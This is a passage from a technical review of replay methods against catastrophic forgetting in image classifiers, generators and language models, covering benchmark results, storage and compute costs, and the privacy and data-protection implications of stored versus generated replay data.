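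As a purely hypothetical example, suppose that every version loses 5% of the fidelity of the images it learns from. This is what would be left of task 1:

| Generator saved after | Learned task 1 from | Fidelity to real images |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Real images | 95% |
| Task 2 | Output of the first version | 90% |
| Task 3 | Output of the second version | 86% |
| Task 4 | Output of the third version | 81% |

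During task 5, the classifier would rehearse task 1 with images at about 81% fidelity and task 4 with images at 95%. The oldest tasks degrade most, even if the loss weights every task equally.

The actual loss of accuracy depends heavily on the data and the type of generator. Shin and colleagues trained five generator-classifier pairs in a row on MNIST, each from scratch on the output of the previous pair. The classifiers' accuracy fell only from 98.81% for the first to 98.56% for the fifth. When van de Ven and colleagues tried a longer sequence of 100 permuted MNIST tasks, the accuracy of standard generative replay fell rapidly after about 15 tasks.

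Masip and colleagues found a much faster decline with diffusion models. After a few tasks, a generated T-shirt still had the right outline but was noisy and had lost most of its detail. Palma and colleagues report scores for such images on Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated and real images as a group (lower is better). On five tasks of clothing pictures, the distance was 184.9 with replay and 67.7 for a generator with no protection against forgetting. The unprotected generator produced mostly the latest classes, but its images were clear.

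The MNIST and clothing results are not directly comparable, because one measures a classifier's accuracy and the other measures image quality. A classifier can often recognise an old class from an outline, so image quality may decline for a while before accuracy does.

### Distillation and trajectory replay

Masip and colleagues traced the decline to what the new generator learns from the old one. In ordinary replay, the old generator passes on only its finished images. If these are slightly blurry, the new one learns to reproduce the blur as part of the data.

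Their remedy, generative distillation, also makes use of the old generator's intermediate steps. The old generator produces an image as before, and the program adds noise to it. The new generator then has to match the old one's prediction of the noise, instead of the noise that the program really added:

$$L_{\text{distil}} = \lVert \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_s, s) - \epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_s, s) \rVert^2$$

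The new generator thus learns how the old one removes noise at every level, which matters more than having a perfect example image. The old network does only one extra calculation per replayed image, and the technique reduced the distance on the clothing pictures from 184.9 to 25.5. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) combines this technique with elastic weight consolidation.

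Trajectory replay, from Palma and colleagues, is the strongest recent method for updating a single generator, and it does not need finished images. It uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns a velocity, which is the direction and speed each point should move to turn noise into an image. In the simplest version, a training point lies on the straight line between random noise $n$ and a real image $x$, and the correct velocity there is $x - n$.

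When a new task arrives, the program lets the old generator start from noise and stops it at a random moment on the way to an image. At that point $y'$, the new generator has to match the old one's velocity. On the new task's data, it learns from points $y$ on the straight lines as usual. With equal weight for each task, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_{\text{new}}(y) - (x-n)\rVert^2 + \left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right)\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_{\text{new}}(y') - v_{\text{old}}(y')\rVert^2$$

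(The formula omits the velocities' dependence on time.) Palma and colleagues prove that the ideal solution generates old and new data in exactly the proportions set by the weights. At each point, it averages the two velocities according to how likely the point is to lie on an old or a new path.

Stopping early halves the number of steps on average and makes the method less sensitive to errors. If the old generator drifts off its ideal path, the new one trains at a slightly different point, but its target is still the velocity the old generator would use there. Any errors in that velocity carry over to the new generator.

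The following distances measure image quality after five tasks of clothing pictures, five of CIFAR-10, and three of ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. All the flow-matching replay results here use equal weights for each task:

| Method | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data at once | 12.5 | 25.9 | 50.7 |
| Flow matching, no protection | 64.6 | 51.2 | 103.4 |
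| Flow matching, ordinary generative replay | 63.9 | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| Diffusion, generative distillation | 25.5 | 38.5 | 85.5 |
| Flow matching, trajectory replay | 22.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 |

Trajectory replay was clearly better than distillation on ImageNet-100 and about equal on CIFAR-10. Palma and colleagues got a better result on CIFAR-10, 31.4, by adjusting the weights at each task. But they chose those weights using validation images from all the tasks so far, and a system that has discarded its old data would not have those images. A faster version that covers each path in at most four jumps reached 35.1 with equal weights.

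A generator was also trained on microscope images of cells from three experiments in turn. On images from the oldest experiment, the final distance was about 71 with ordinary replay and about 40 with trajectory replay. Distillation did worse overall than no protection against forgetting, so its success on everyday images may not carry over to other data.

These tests measure how well the generator keeps its own abilities. Palma and colleagues did not use the images to protect a classifier from forgetting. A classifier would still need finished images with labels, so part of the saving in steps would be lost.

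### Generating features instead of images

Another way to make the generator's task easier is to have it produce features instead of images. An image has thousands of pixel values that must fit together, while the features in a later layer leave out much of the detail that does not help with classification. Van de Ven and colleagues' improved method, *brain-inspired replay*, does this on CIFAR-100. They trained the classifier's image-processing layers on CIFAR-10, then froze them. The generator produces features like those these layers output, and replay trains only the layers above.

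The method also merges the generator into the classifier by adding connections from the later layers back to the earlier ones, so there is no separate model to train. It generates samples by class and labels them with probabilities. For each class, it switches off a different random set of units in the generating part, which reduces interference between classes.

When van de Ven and colleagues added and removed these changes one at a time, feature replay usually had the largest effect. None of the changes was enough alone, and on the class-incremental test, combining them all improved performance by more than the sum of their separate gains. The generated features were also more realistic and more varied than features computed from the standard generator's images.

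As with stored features, the main limitation is the frozen layers, which cannot adapt to images very different from those they were first trained on. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) also relies on a frozen pretrained network, and it stores a distribution of features to sample from later.

### Starting from a pretrained generator

Byun and colleagues avoid compounding errors by starting each task from the original pretrained Stable Diffusion instead of the version adapted to the previous task. They adapt the model to the current task's real images, then generate and store a fixed set of samples. Every generator therefore learns from real images rather than from an earlier generator's samples. The method is a hybrid of exact and generative replay because it keeps a buffer but fills it with generated samples.

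Byun and colleagues then compared ordinary replay of these samples with keeping a separate classifier for each task and using the samples to train a router, a network that decides which classifier should handle a new input. The router worked better on all the image and text benchmarks they tried. They suggest that their generators captured the differences between whole datasets, such as photographs and sketches, more accurately than the differences between classes. Their tests were domain-incremental, so every classifier was trained on all the classes.

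Another approach leaves the generator unchanged and stores only text. DREAM, the method in *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut*, uses a vision-language model to describe the real images of each class, including their colours, poses and backgrounds. Later, a frozen generator produces new images from these descriptions. The generator cannot forget because it is frozen, but much of what it produces comes from its own pretraining rather than from the images the classifier was trained on.

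The old classes now consist entirely of generated images and the new ones of real images, so the classifier can tell old from new by small signs of artificial origin. At test time every image is real, so the classifier mistakes old classes for new ones. Meng and colleagues demonstrated this with four tasks of five classes each, using unmodified Stable Diffusion to generate images of the old classes. Accuracy was 89.31% on the newest classes but between 48% and 51% on the older groups. A classifier trained on real images of all the classes scored at least 80% on every group.

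DREAM reduces the problem by also generating images of the new classes and comparing them with the real ones to find which features differ only because of an image's origin. It then shrinks these differences by 80%. Removing them completely gave worse results, because the same features also carry some information about the classes. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, these corrections and a further step that pulls generated and real features of each class together raised average accuracy from 33.27% to 69.73%, using the same generated images. Accuracy was still 68.84% when Stable Diffusion 1.5 replaced the newer Qwen-Image. The classifier's ability to tell real images from generated ones had therefore reduced accuracy more than poor image quality had.

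## Forgetting prevented, and the cost in memory and computing

On images of handwritten digits, a simple generator usually prevents about as much forgetting as a small buffer, and sometimes more. On colour photographs, the buffer prevents much more forgetting, unless the generator has already been trained on a large amount of outside data. Few studies give the generator and the buffer equal memory, so memory size matters as much as accuracy when comparing them.

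### Early comparisons

In 2022, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias put both kinds of replay through the same tests, with similar classifiers and training. The exact-replay methods could store 100 images per class. Standard generative replay produced whole images, while brain-inspired replay produced features. These are the final accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Split MNIST, task known | Split MNIST, class-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, task known | Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
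|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.32 | 19.89 | 61.43 | 7.71 |
| Standard generative replay | 99.50 | 90.35 | 71.40 | 9.67 |
| Brain-inspired replay | 99.61 | 94.41 | 79.14 | 25.81 |
| Experience replay | 98.98 | 88.79 | 76.43 | 37.57 |
| A-GEM | 98.54 | 65.10 | 73.30 | 20.38 |
| All data at once | 99.67 | 98.17 | 78.78 | 49.78 |

In the class-incremental tests, both generative methods beat experience replay on digits. On CIFAR-100, standard generative replay did barely better than training without any protection against forgetting, and experience replay was nearly four times as accurate as standard generative replay.

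Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias warn that comparing the two kinds of memory directly "can be arbitrary", because the result depends heavily on the buffer's size and the type of generator. In their digit experiments, the buffer held 1,000 images of 784 bytes each, or 0.8 MB. The methods with a generator had up to three times as many parameters as the others, or up to about 4 MB extra based on the reported layer sizes. On CIFAR-100, the buffer held 10,000 images (a fifth of the training set, or 31 MB), and the generative methods used up to about 53 MB extra. Generative replay therefore needed more memory than the buffer to do slightly better on digits, and it did worse on CIFAR-100 even though it may have used more memory there too.

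*Three scenarios for continual learning* varied the number of stored images. In class-incremental learning, one stored image per class was enough to beat every regularisation method, but matching generative replay took far more. On ten tasks of Permuted MNIST, replaying 50,000 stored images gave lower accuracy than using a generator with soft labels (the old classifier's probabilities for each class). Judging by its layer sizes, the generator has about 4.4 million weights and takes up 17 MB, a third of the 51 MB that the images take up uncompressed. Generative replay reached 96.38% accuracy with soft labels and 92.19% without them.

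Permuted MNIST suits a generator unusually well. It has 600,000 training images in 100 classes, but they are all simple digits, and shuffled pixels don't hamper a generator made of fully connected layers. On Split MNIST, iCaRL with 2,000 stored images (1.6 MB) scored 94.57%, while the generator with soft labels (about 4.3 MB) scored 91.79%.

Krawczyk and Gepperth (2024), in *An analysis of best-practice strategies for replay and rehearsal in continual learning*, compared a buffer of 50 samples per class with three generators. One was a variational autoencoder, one a standard GAN and one a Wasserstein GAN, a variant with more stable training. All three could generate samples of a requested class. Here are the final accuracies on five class-incremental tasks of two classes each:

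| Dataset | Stored samples | Variational autoencoder | Wasserstein GAN | Standard GAN | All data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The experiments on the two colour datasets used stored or generated features from a frozen network instead of images, and the stored features gave better results than the generated ones. The standard GAN often suffered from mode collapse.

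The two methods again used very different amounts of memory. The 500 stored digits need about 0.4 MB, while the autoencoder's layers need roughly 30 MB, enough to store two thirds of MNIST's training images. The autoencoder's win on digits is therefore weak evidence of which method is better at equal memory. On the colour datasets, the buffer won with about 4 MB, against at least 46 MB for the autoencoder.

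The ranking also changed with the order and size of the tasks. Krawczyk and Gepperth ran tests on E-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits. With successive tasks of 2, 10, 3, 10 and 5 classes, the autoencoder scored 0.71 and the buffer 0.54. With a first task of 20 classes followed by ten single-class tasks, the buffer scored 0.64 and the autoencoder 0.44. On MNIST with one digit per task, the buffer scored only 0.15, far below other studies' results on the same split. Krawczyk and Gepperth suspect that the classifier stayed close to its solution for the first task because they did not reset it between tasks.

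### The low scores in Guo and colleagues' tests

Guo and colleagues measured accuracy on clean data before testing their backdoors. Generative replay did very badly on two of the three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Generative replay, ResNet18 | A-GEM, ResNet18 | Generative replay, small network | A-GEM, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Permuted MNIST | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
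| Split CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

ResNet18 is a standard image classifier with 18 layers. Guo and colleagues describe their tests as task-based. If this means the classifier only had to choose between the two classes of a known task, guessing would give 0.5 on Split CIFAR-10, so 0.64 is a poor result. They blame the low score on the quality of the generator.

A weak generator cannot fully explain the Permuted MNIST result. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, a plain variational autoencoder gave 92.52% when the task was known, and even a network with no protection against forgetting scored 81.79%. *Class-Incremental Learning Using Generative Experience Replay Based on Time-aware Regularization* (2023) reports 91.53% for standard generative replay on the harder class-incremental version. The classifier alone cannot explain the result either, since the same ResNet18 reached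 0.89 with A-GEM.

The difference may be partly due to training. Guo and colleagues trained for 100 passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.001, or about 47,000 updates per task on Permuted MNIST if every task got all 100 passes. *Three scenarios for continual learning* used 5,000 updates per task and a learning rate ten times lower. Longer training with larger steps gives the classifier more chance to learn the faults in replayed images. This explanation is only a guess, but a rerun with the shorter schedule could test it.

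A weak generator better explains the results on Split CIFAR-10. Standard generative replay also failed on CIFAR-100 in class-incremental tests, with accuracy of 9.67% in van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias's study and 6.22% in the 2023 paper. When the task was known, however, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias found a gap of only two percentage points between generative replay and A-GEM, while Guo and colleagues found a gap of 27. Van de Ven and colleagues' classifier had frozen, pretrained early layers, which bad replay images could not damage.

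A current generator would probably close most of the gap on Split CIFAR-10. In *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut*, a classifier that replayed uncorrected images from Qwen-Image scored about 82% on ten tasks of CIFAR-100 when given the task. Each of those tasks has ten classes, which makes it harder than a Split CIFAR-10 task with two. Guo and colleagues' low scores therefore reflect one implementation rather than a limit of generative replay.

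### Recent comparisons with diffusion generators

When the classifier doesn't know the task, much depends on DREAM's correction for the difference between real and generated images. The following results come from class-incremental tests, in per cent:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 42.84 | 24.72 | 20.06 |
| Generated images, uncorrected | 55.48 | 33.27 | 24.68 |
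| Best listed method with stored images | 74.93 | 69.98 | 47.79 |
| DREAM | 88.98 | 69.73 | 52.92 |
| All data at once | 91.05 | 70.45 | 58.55 |

These figures are averages of the accuracy after each task, which makes them higher than final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, for example, a classifier that recognised only the newest two classes would score 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20% after the five tasks, so its average would be 46% even though its final accuracy was 20%. Some of the competing results come from earlier papers rather than new runs, so differences in training may explain part of the gaps.

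A more controlled test in the same paper added real images of old classes to DREAM's replay data. On ten tasks of CIFAR-100, accuracy changed as follows:

| Share of real old-class data | 0 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.73% | 73.21% | 74.63% | 77.78% | 79.97% | 79.37% |

A tenth of the old data is 50 images per class, or at most 14 MB for the 90 old classes. Adding this buffer to a strong generator improved accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. The full set of real images improved it by nearly 10 points.

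Stored images also gave higher accuracy than generated ones in *LoRA-Loop* (2025), which protects a vision-language model, a network that relates images to text, from forgetting. It trains small adapters for an image generator on a few real examples and replays the generated images. Final accuracy was 85.9%, with a listed 30.79 MB of storage. The smallest buffer of real images, with two per class, gave 86.9% but used about four times as much storage, at 118.95 MB. Eight real images per class gave 88.1% with 327.94 MB.

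Generated samples can also be more varied than stored ones. *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes* (2025) gave both methods 500 replay samples per old task for a detector of forged faces. The generated samples scored higher on three measures of diversity, and replaying more of them improved detection. But distortions can also raise diversity scores, because they make images differ from each other.

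### Storage and the break-even point

A colour image of 32×32 pixels takes up 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 bytes uncompressed. A generator with 10 million parameters of 4 bytes each takes up 40 MB. The number of images that would fill the same space is

$$N = \frac{P \times b}{s}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $b$ is the number of bytes per parameter and $s$ is the size of a stored image. For this generator, $N$ is about 13,000 images, roughly a quarter of CIFAR-10's training set. A buffer with fewer images is smaller than the generator, and a buffer with more is larger.

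The size of each image moves this point a great deal. The compression rates below are illustrative:

| Stored image | Bytes per image | Images in 40 MB |
|---|---|---|
| 28×28, greyscale | 784 | 51,000 |
| 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 13,000 |
| 32×32, colour, compressed to half | 1,536 | 26,000 |
| 256×256, colour | 196,608 | 200 |
| 256×256, colour, compressed to a tenth | 19,661 | 2,000 |

Larger images take more memory to store, but a generator for large, detailed images also has to be bigger. *Generative Feature Replay For Class-Incremental Learning* (2020) calculates that 2,000 stored images need 6.2 MB at 32×32 pixels and 375 MB at 256×256. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about a billion parameters and takes up 2 GB at 2 bytes each. The same space holds about 10,000 uncompressed images of 256×256 pixels, or 100,000 compressed to a tenth of their size. The ImageNet subset in the DREAM tests has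 130,000 training images (1,300 for each of 100 classes), so most of them would fit at that compression.

If the generated samples remain good enough, halving the generator's bytes per parameter halves the break-even number of images, which favours the generator.

A buffer can also save space by storing features instead of the original data. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) tested this on an image generator that had to learn new subjects, storing compact codes in place of images. At comparable memory, storing codes led to less forgetting than storing images, and a small buffer of codes outperformed a much larger buffer of images. But when the buffer was small, choosing which codes to keep by their similarity caused more forgetting than training with no protection.

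Stored features may lose their advantage over stored images when memory is plentiful. *Towards Experience Replay for Class-Incremental Learning in Fully-Binary Networks* (2025) tested very compact networks whose weights and signals take only two values. Stored features did better below 25 Mb, and stored images did better above it. The features of the whole training set already fit in 25 Mb, so more memory could not improve their results. Features can also take up more space than images. Each feature record in Krawczyk and Gepperth's tests has 2,048 numbers and takes up 8 KB at 4 bytes per number, more than twice as much as the CIFAR-10 image it came from.

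A buffer that grows with each task can eventually take up more memory than the generator. If every task adds ten classes and the buffer keeps 100 images of each, at 32×32 pixels, it grows by 1,000 images per task and exceeds the generator's 40 MB during the fourteenth task. With 20 images per class, it exceeds 40 MB only after 65 tasks. A buffer fixed at a smaller size than the generator stays smaller, but it keeps fewer images per class as classes are added.

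With one adapter per task, the generator's storage also grows with each task. The DREAM paper estimates about 2 million adapter parameters for DiffClass. If each task needs an adapter of that size, it adds 8 MB, as much as 2,600 images of 32×32 pixels. For tasks of ten classes, the adapters therefore save space only if the buffer would keep more than 260 such images per class. At 224×224 pixels, they save space from about six uncompressed images per class, not counting the generator they modify.

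These figures cover only what the system keeps between tasks. While a single generator learns a new task, its old copy must also be kept to supply samples, which raises the memory needed from 40 MB to 80 MB. Replay images generated in advance take up space too. Before the last of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, 500 images for each of the 90 old classes would take up 138 MB uncompressed, almost as much as the original training set.

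### Computing

Exact replay adds little computation beyond training the classifier on the replayed samples. If each update uses as many old samples as new ones, the computation needed to train the classifier roughly doubles. Generative replay also requires this extra training, plus computation to train the generator, generate the samples and label them.

A rough count shows where most of the work goes. Let $G$ be the cost of running the generator's network once on one image. Training on an image costs about $3G$, because working out the gradients takes about twice as much computation as running the network. For one new image and one replayed image, training the generator therefore costs $6G$. Sampling adds $G$ for each step that the generator needs to produce the replayed image:

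| Generator | Steps per image | Training | Sampling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN or variational autoencoder | 1 | $6G$ | $1G$ | $7G$ |
| Diffusion, fast version | 10 | $6G$ | $10G$ | $16G$ |
| Diffusion, original version | 1,000 | $6G$ | $1{,}000G$ | $1{,}006G$ |

$G$ differs between generators, so the totals show only how the computation is divided. In the original diffusion method, sampling accounts for more than 99% of the computation. Generating a fixed set of images once and reusing it for many passes reduces the sampling per pass, but the classifier then sees the same images repeatedly, as it does with a buffer.

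Krawczyk and Gepperth got their best results from generative replay when every class had the same number of samples. Giving the old tasks more weight in the loss takes less computing but was generally less accurate. For ten tasks with 5,000 new images each, balanced replay generates 5,000 images before the second task, 10,000 before the third, and so on, for a total of 225,000. Generating 5,000 images before each task after the first would bring the total to 45,000.

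On SVHN features, with one class per task, a pass through the training data took 25 seconds for the variational autoencoder, 52 for the standard GAN and 90 for the Wasserstein GAN. At 100 passes per task, training takes about 42, 87 and 150 minutes per task on a consumer graphics card. A buffer doesn't require training a generator. Resetting the generator before each task made little difference to accuracy, so a system can keep the old weights if this makes training faster.

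A frozen generator needs no training either, but a large one can take just as long overall. The DREAM paper gives these approximate times per CIFAR-100 task, without the classifier's training:

| Method | Training the generator | Generating images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffClass, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 50 min | 50 min | 100 min |
| DREAM, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0 | 50 min | 50 min |
| DREAM, Qwen-Image | 0 | 100 min | 100 min |

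The DiffClass times are estimates because its code is not public. DREAM corrects the features in less than a minute. With Qwen-Image, slower generation uses up all the time saved on training, and accuracy is only about one percentage point higher than with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Pretrained generators and outside knowledge

A pretrained generator can produce images of apples and bicycles even if the classifier has never been trained on them. When it replays those classes, some of the information therefore comes from its pretraining data. A buffer contains only what the system has kept from its own tasks, so comparing the two methods tests memory plus outside knowledge against memory alone.

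DREAM's results suggest how much a method's other ingredients can add. With all the real old-class images available, it scored 79.37% on CIFAR-100, compared with 70.45% for ordinary training on all the data at once. Both had all the real images, so the difference of about nine percentage points must have another cause. DREAM also trains on generated images of new classes, corrects the features and learns from the previous classifier, and its training schedule may help too. Without real old images, it scored 69.73%, which is close to the result from ordinary training but nearly ten points below its own score with those images. The ten-point gap is the better measure of what DREAM loses by not storing them.

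The comparison with DiffClass points more directly to outside knowledge. DiffClass adapts Stable Diffusion to the real images of each task and reached 68.05%, while DREAM left Stable Diffusion 1.5 unchanged and reached 68.08% without filtering the images. The generator may therefore have contained much of the information the classifier needed about these everyday classes from the start. The evidence is indirect, since DREAM also used detailed descriptions of the real images and corrected the features.

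Storage figures often leave out the pretrained generator. DREAM's comparison lists no extra parameters because it counts only those that need training. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes up 2 GB, enough space to store CIFAR-100's entire training set 13 times. LoRA-Loop's figure of 30.79 MB can hardly include a generator of that size either.

Even text descriptions take up noticeable space. DREAM generates one for every training image, and its printed example, for a CIFAR-10 horse, is about 1,000 characters long. That is about a third the size of the uncompressed image, so descriptions of such small images save less space than one might expect.

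Leaving the generator out of the memory and computing totals makes sense if an organisation already has it for other work or shares it among many classifiers. Each new classifier then adds only its descriptions or adapters. Someone choosing a practical system can also reasonably use any available model. The benefit will probably be smaller for subjects rare in public images, such as faults in one factory's products.

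Researchers would have to give both methods the same outside help to find out which kind of memory prevents more forgetting. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias did this for the classifier by starting every method on CIFAR-100 from the same pretrained image-processing layers. A similar test could add generated images to the real ones used in exact replay, then compare the methods' accuracy with and without counting the generator's storage.

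### Replay in language models

A language model can generate its own replay data, so it needs no separate generator. It learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and can then continue texts it wasn't trained on. Comparing exact and generative replay is fairer for text than for images, because the model has the same pretraining whether it replays old text or its own.

Exact replay mixes old text into the new training data. A small amount may be enough. The survey *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025) describes CT0, a method that replays 1% of the old instruction data for each task. Text also takes up little space, since a thousand words of English need about 6 KB uncompressed, as much as two CIFAR images.

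Language models, like image models, can overfit to a small replay buffer. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained a language model on new facts while replaying the same text in each of 24 passes. Perplexity on test text, a measure of how poorly the model predicts that text, rose from 24.6 to 172. Drawing a fresh sample of old text for each pass prevented this. In one test, perplexity on Wikipedia text ended at 10.78, better than the original model's 11.71, and the model learned 17.4% of the new facts.

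The model learned a larger share of the facts (25.1%) and had lower perplexity (10.31) when old text made up 10% of the training data instead of 30%. These gains applied only to the kind of text that the model replayed, so a test on that kind of text can miss forgetting on other kinds.

Generative replay for language models goes back to LAMOL (2019), in which a special token prompts the model to write examples of its earlier tasks. These are then mixed with the new data. In Self-Synthesized Rehearsal (2024), the model is shown some examples and writes similar ones. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) explains that the method then refines the answers and selects a varied set.

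Newer methods manage without examples. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), replay works as follows:

1. Before a new task, keep a copy of the current model.
2. Give the copy a single starting token, with no question or task name.
3. Let it write until it produces an end token or reaches 384 tokens.
4. Repeat this 300 times, with random choices of words to vary the texts.
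5. Discard empty texts and train the new model on the rest along with the new data.

The whole set has at most about 115,000 tokens, and the program needs it only for that task.

A compromise between exact and generative replay is to store the old prompts and have a frozen copy of the model regenerate the answers. *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation* (2026) does this and trains the new model to match the old one's probabilities for every possible next token. The stored prompts keep the replay focused on the old tasks, which text generated from a single starting token may not cover.

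*Forgetting in Language Models* explains why training on the model's own text should work. The aim is to keep the new model's probabilities, $p_{\text{new}}$, close to those of the old model, $p_{\text{old}}$. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{old}}}\left[\log p_{\text{old}}(x) - \log p_{\text{new}}(x)\right]$$

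The average is over texts $x$ sampled from the old model. The first term does not depend on the new model, so training can reduce the divergence only through the second, $-\log p_{\text{new}}(x)$, which is the ordinary loss for predicting text. Training with this loss on samples from the old model therefore reduces the divergence on average, although a limited number of samples gives only a noisy estimate of the average loss.

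The program can also compare the two models' probabilities directly at each token. This gives more information than the one token the old model chose, much as soft labels do for images, but it requires running the old model during training. Storing the old model's probabilities instead would take far too much space. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 2 bytes per probability, each position in the text would need 200 KB.

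*Forgetting in Language Models* tested both versions. A model with 2 million parameters learned addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn, and replaying its own text eliminated forgetting. In a more realistic test, training the model to match its old probabilities led to the least forgetting with both real and self-generated text. Ordinary training on the replayed text was only slightly worse.

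*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) compared training on self-generated text with training on a matching amount of text from the large public collection Common Corpus. It tested whether models fresh from pretraining gained abilities, not whether they forgot earlier tasks. The small model Qwen2.5-0.5B temporarily improved at structured reasoning, mathematics and code when it trained on its own text, but not when it trained on the public text. The two kinds of text gave comparable results only on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which test general knowledge and truthfulness.

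The effect depended on the model and did not last, so it is weak evidence for self-generated replay in general. But the experiment did remove generated passages that shared eight consecutive words or tokens with a test question, to reduce the chance that the model was training on the answers. Comparisons with pretrained image generators need a similar check, because the generators' pretraining data may include test images or close copies.

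The memory and computing requirements also differ from those for images. A language model that generates its own replay text needs a second copy of its weights during training, but no extra permanent storage. Generating a token takes about one run of the network, and training on it takes about as much computation as three runs. Replaying each generated text once therefore takes roughly a third more computation than replaying stored text. Training time can increase by more than that, because the model has to generate one token at a time but can train on all the tokens of a stored text at once.

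## What each memory reveals about past data

When Shin and colleagues introduced deep generative replay in 2017, they suggested using it where privacy matters, because it retains old knowledge without revisiting the real data. Their experiments measured accuracy but did not test privacy. Later papers repeated the argument. *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, for example, cites medicine as a field where storing and replaying original data is a privacy risk.

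The privacy of a replay method depends on whether the system keeps raw records, whether anyone can recover records from what it keeps, and whether it can delete one person's data. Generative replay has a clear advantage on the first, since it discards the raw records. Its advantage on the second is less certain, because a generator that imitates the old data closely prevents more forgetting but could also reveal that data. Deleting one person's data can be harder with a generator than with a buffer.

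### Stored records and data protection law

Anyone who copies a buffer gets the original samples and their labels without having to attack a model. A 500-image buffer holds 1% of Split CIFAR-10's training images. If these were records of people, a breach would expose a few of them completely and the rest not at all. Larger buffers expose more. The one van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias used for CIFAR-100 held a fifth of the training set. Someone who steals a generator must try to extract records from it. But every training record helped shape the generator, so people whose records a buffer would have dropped are also at risk.

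The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a buffer of identifiable records as it does to any other database. Under Article 5(1)(e), an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires, with some exceptions for research and archives. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure in certain cases, such as when they withdraw their consent and the organisation has no other legal ground for using the data. A hospital that wants to keep old scans to prevent forgetting therefore has to justify keeping them. *Differentially Private Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2019) starts from the problem that hospitals may have to delete patient data, which exposes their networks to catastrophic forgetting. The GDPR's rules still apply when an organisation stores features instead of images, if it can link each record to a person.

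A generator is not automatically exempt from data protection law either. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, argues in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. A generator's legal status therefore depends partly on how well attacks on it work.

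### What the classifier reveals about replayed samples

An attacker who never sees the buffer may still learn about its contents from the classifier. Membership inference means using a model to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with one disease, membership reveals a patient's diagnosis. In the simplest attack, the attacker computes the model's loss on the record and guesses that the model trained on it if the loss is low. Better attacks also account for how difficult each record is, since some records have a low loss even when the model hasn't trained on them.

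Replay produces the kind of difference in loss that membership inference attacks use. In *Rehearsal revealed*, Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) trained classifiers with 50 or 100 stored images per task. After a classifier learned a second task, its loss on the first task was low for stored images but higher for test images. They studied accuracy, not membership inference, but a gap like this should make stored images easier to identify.

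Training repeatedly on the same stored data probably exposes it more. In Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments with an 85-image buffer, the classifier was trained on each stored image about 29 times per task. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment by Kandpal and colleagues in which a language model trained for twice as many passes reproduced training text word for word three times as often.

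Records become harder to detect after a model stops training on them. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, added a small batch of examples to the training of an ImageNet classifier, repeated it ten times and never used it again. At first, their attack detected with very high precision whether a model had trained on these examples. After ten more passes through the other data, precision had fallen to about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Exact replay would plausibly prevent this decline for the samples in the buffer, because the classifier keeps training on them. With generative replay, the classifier trains on each original record during only one task, so the record's traces have more chance to fade.

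Fading is not guaranteed, though. Jagielski and colleagues found that models trained without randomness do not forget in this sense. They also point out that a model can lose accuracy on old data and still carry detectable traces of individual records, so catastrophic forgetting does not prove that those records are private.

Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, studied traces of past data in networks trained on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. They called an image memorised if networks were much more likely to classify it correctly when it was in their training data. Accuracy on memorised images fell sharply within two further tasks when the buffer held 500 images, but stayed high when all past data was available. With a method that keeps no buffer, accuracy fell but did not drop straight to zero, which they interpret as a sign that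 some trace remains.

This is weak evidence of a privacy risk. Kozal and colleagues identified the memorised images by training on all the classes together, and one of their tests suggests that a continual learner may not memorise the same images. A network may also classify an image correctly because it has learned the class well.

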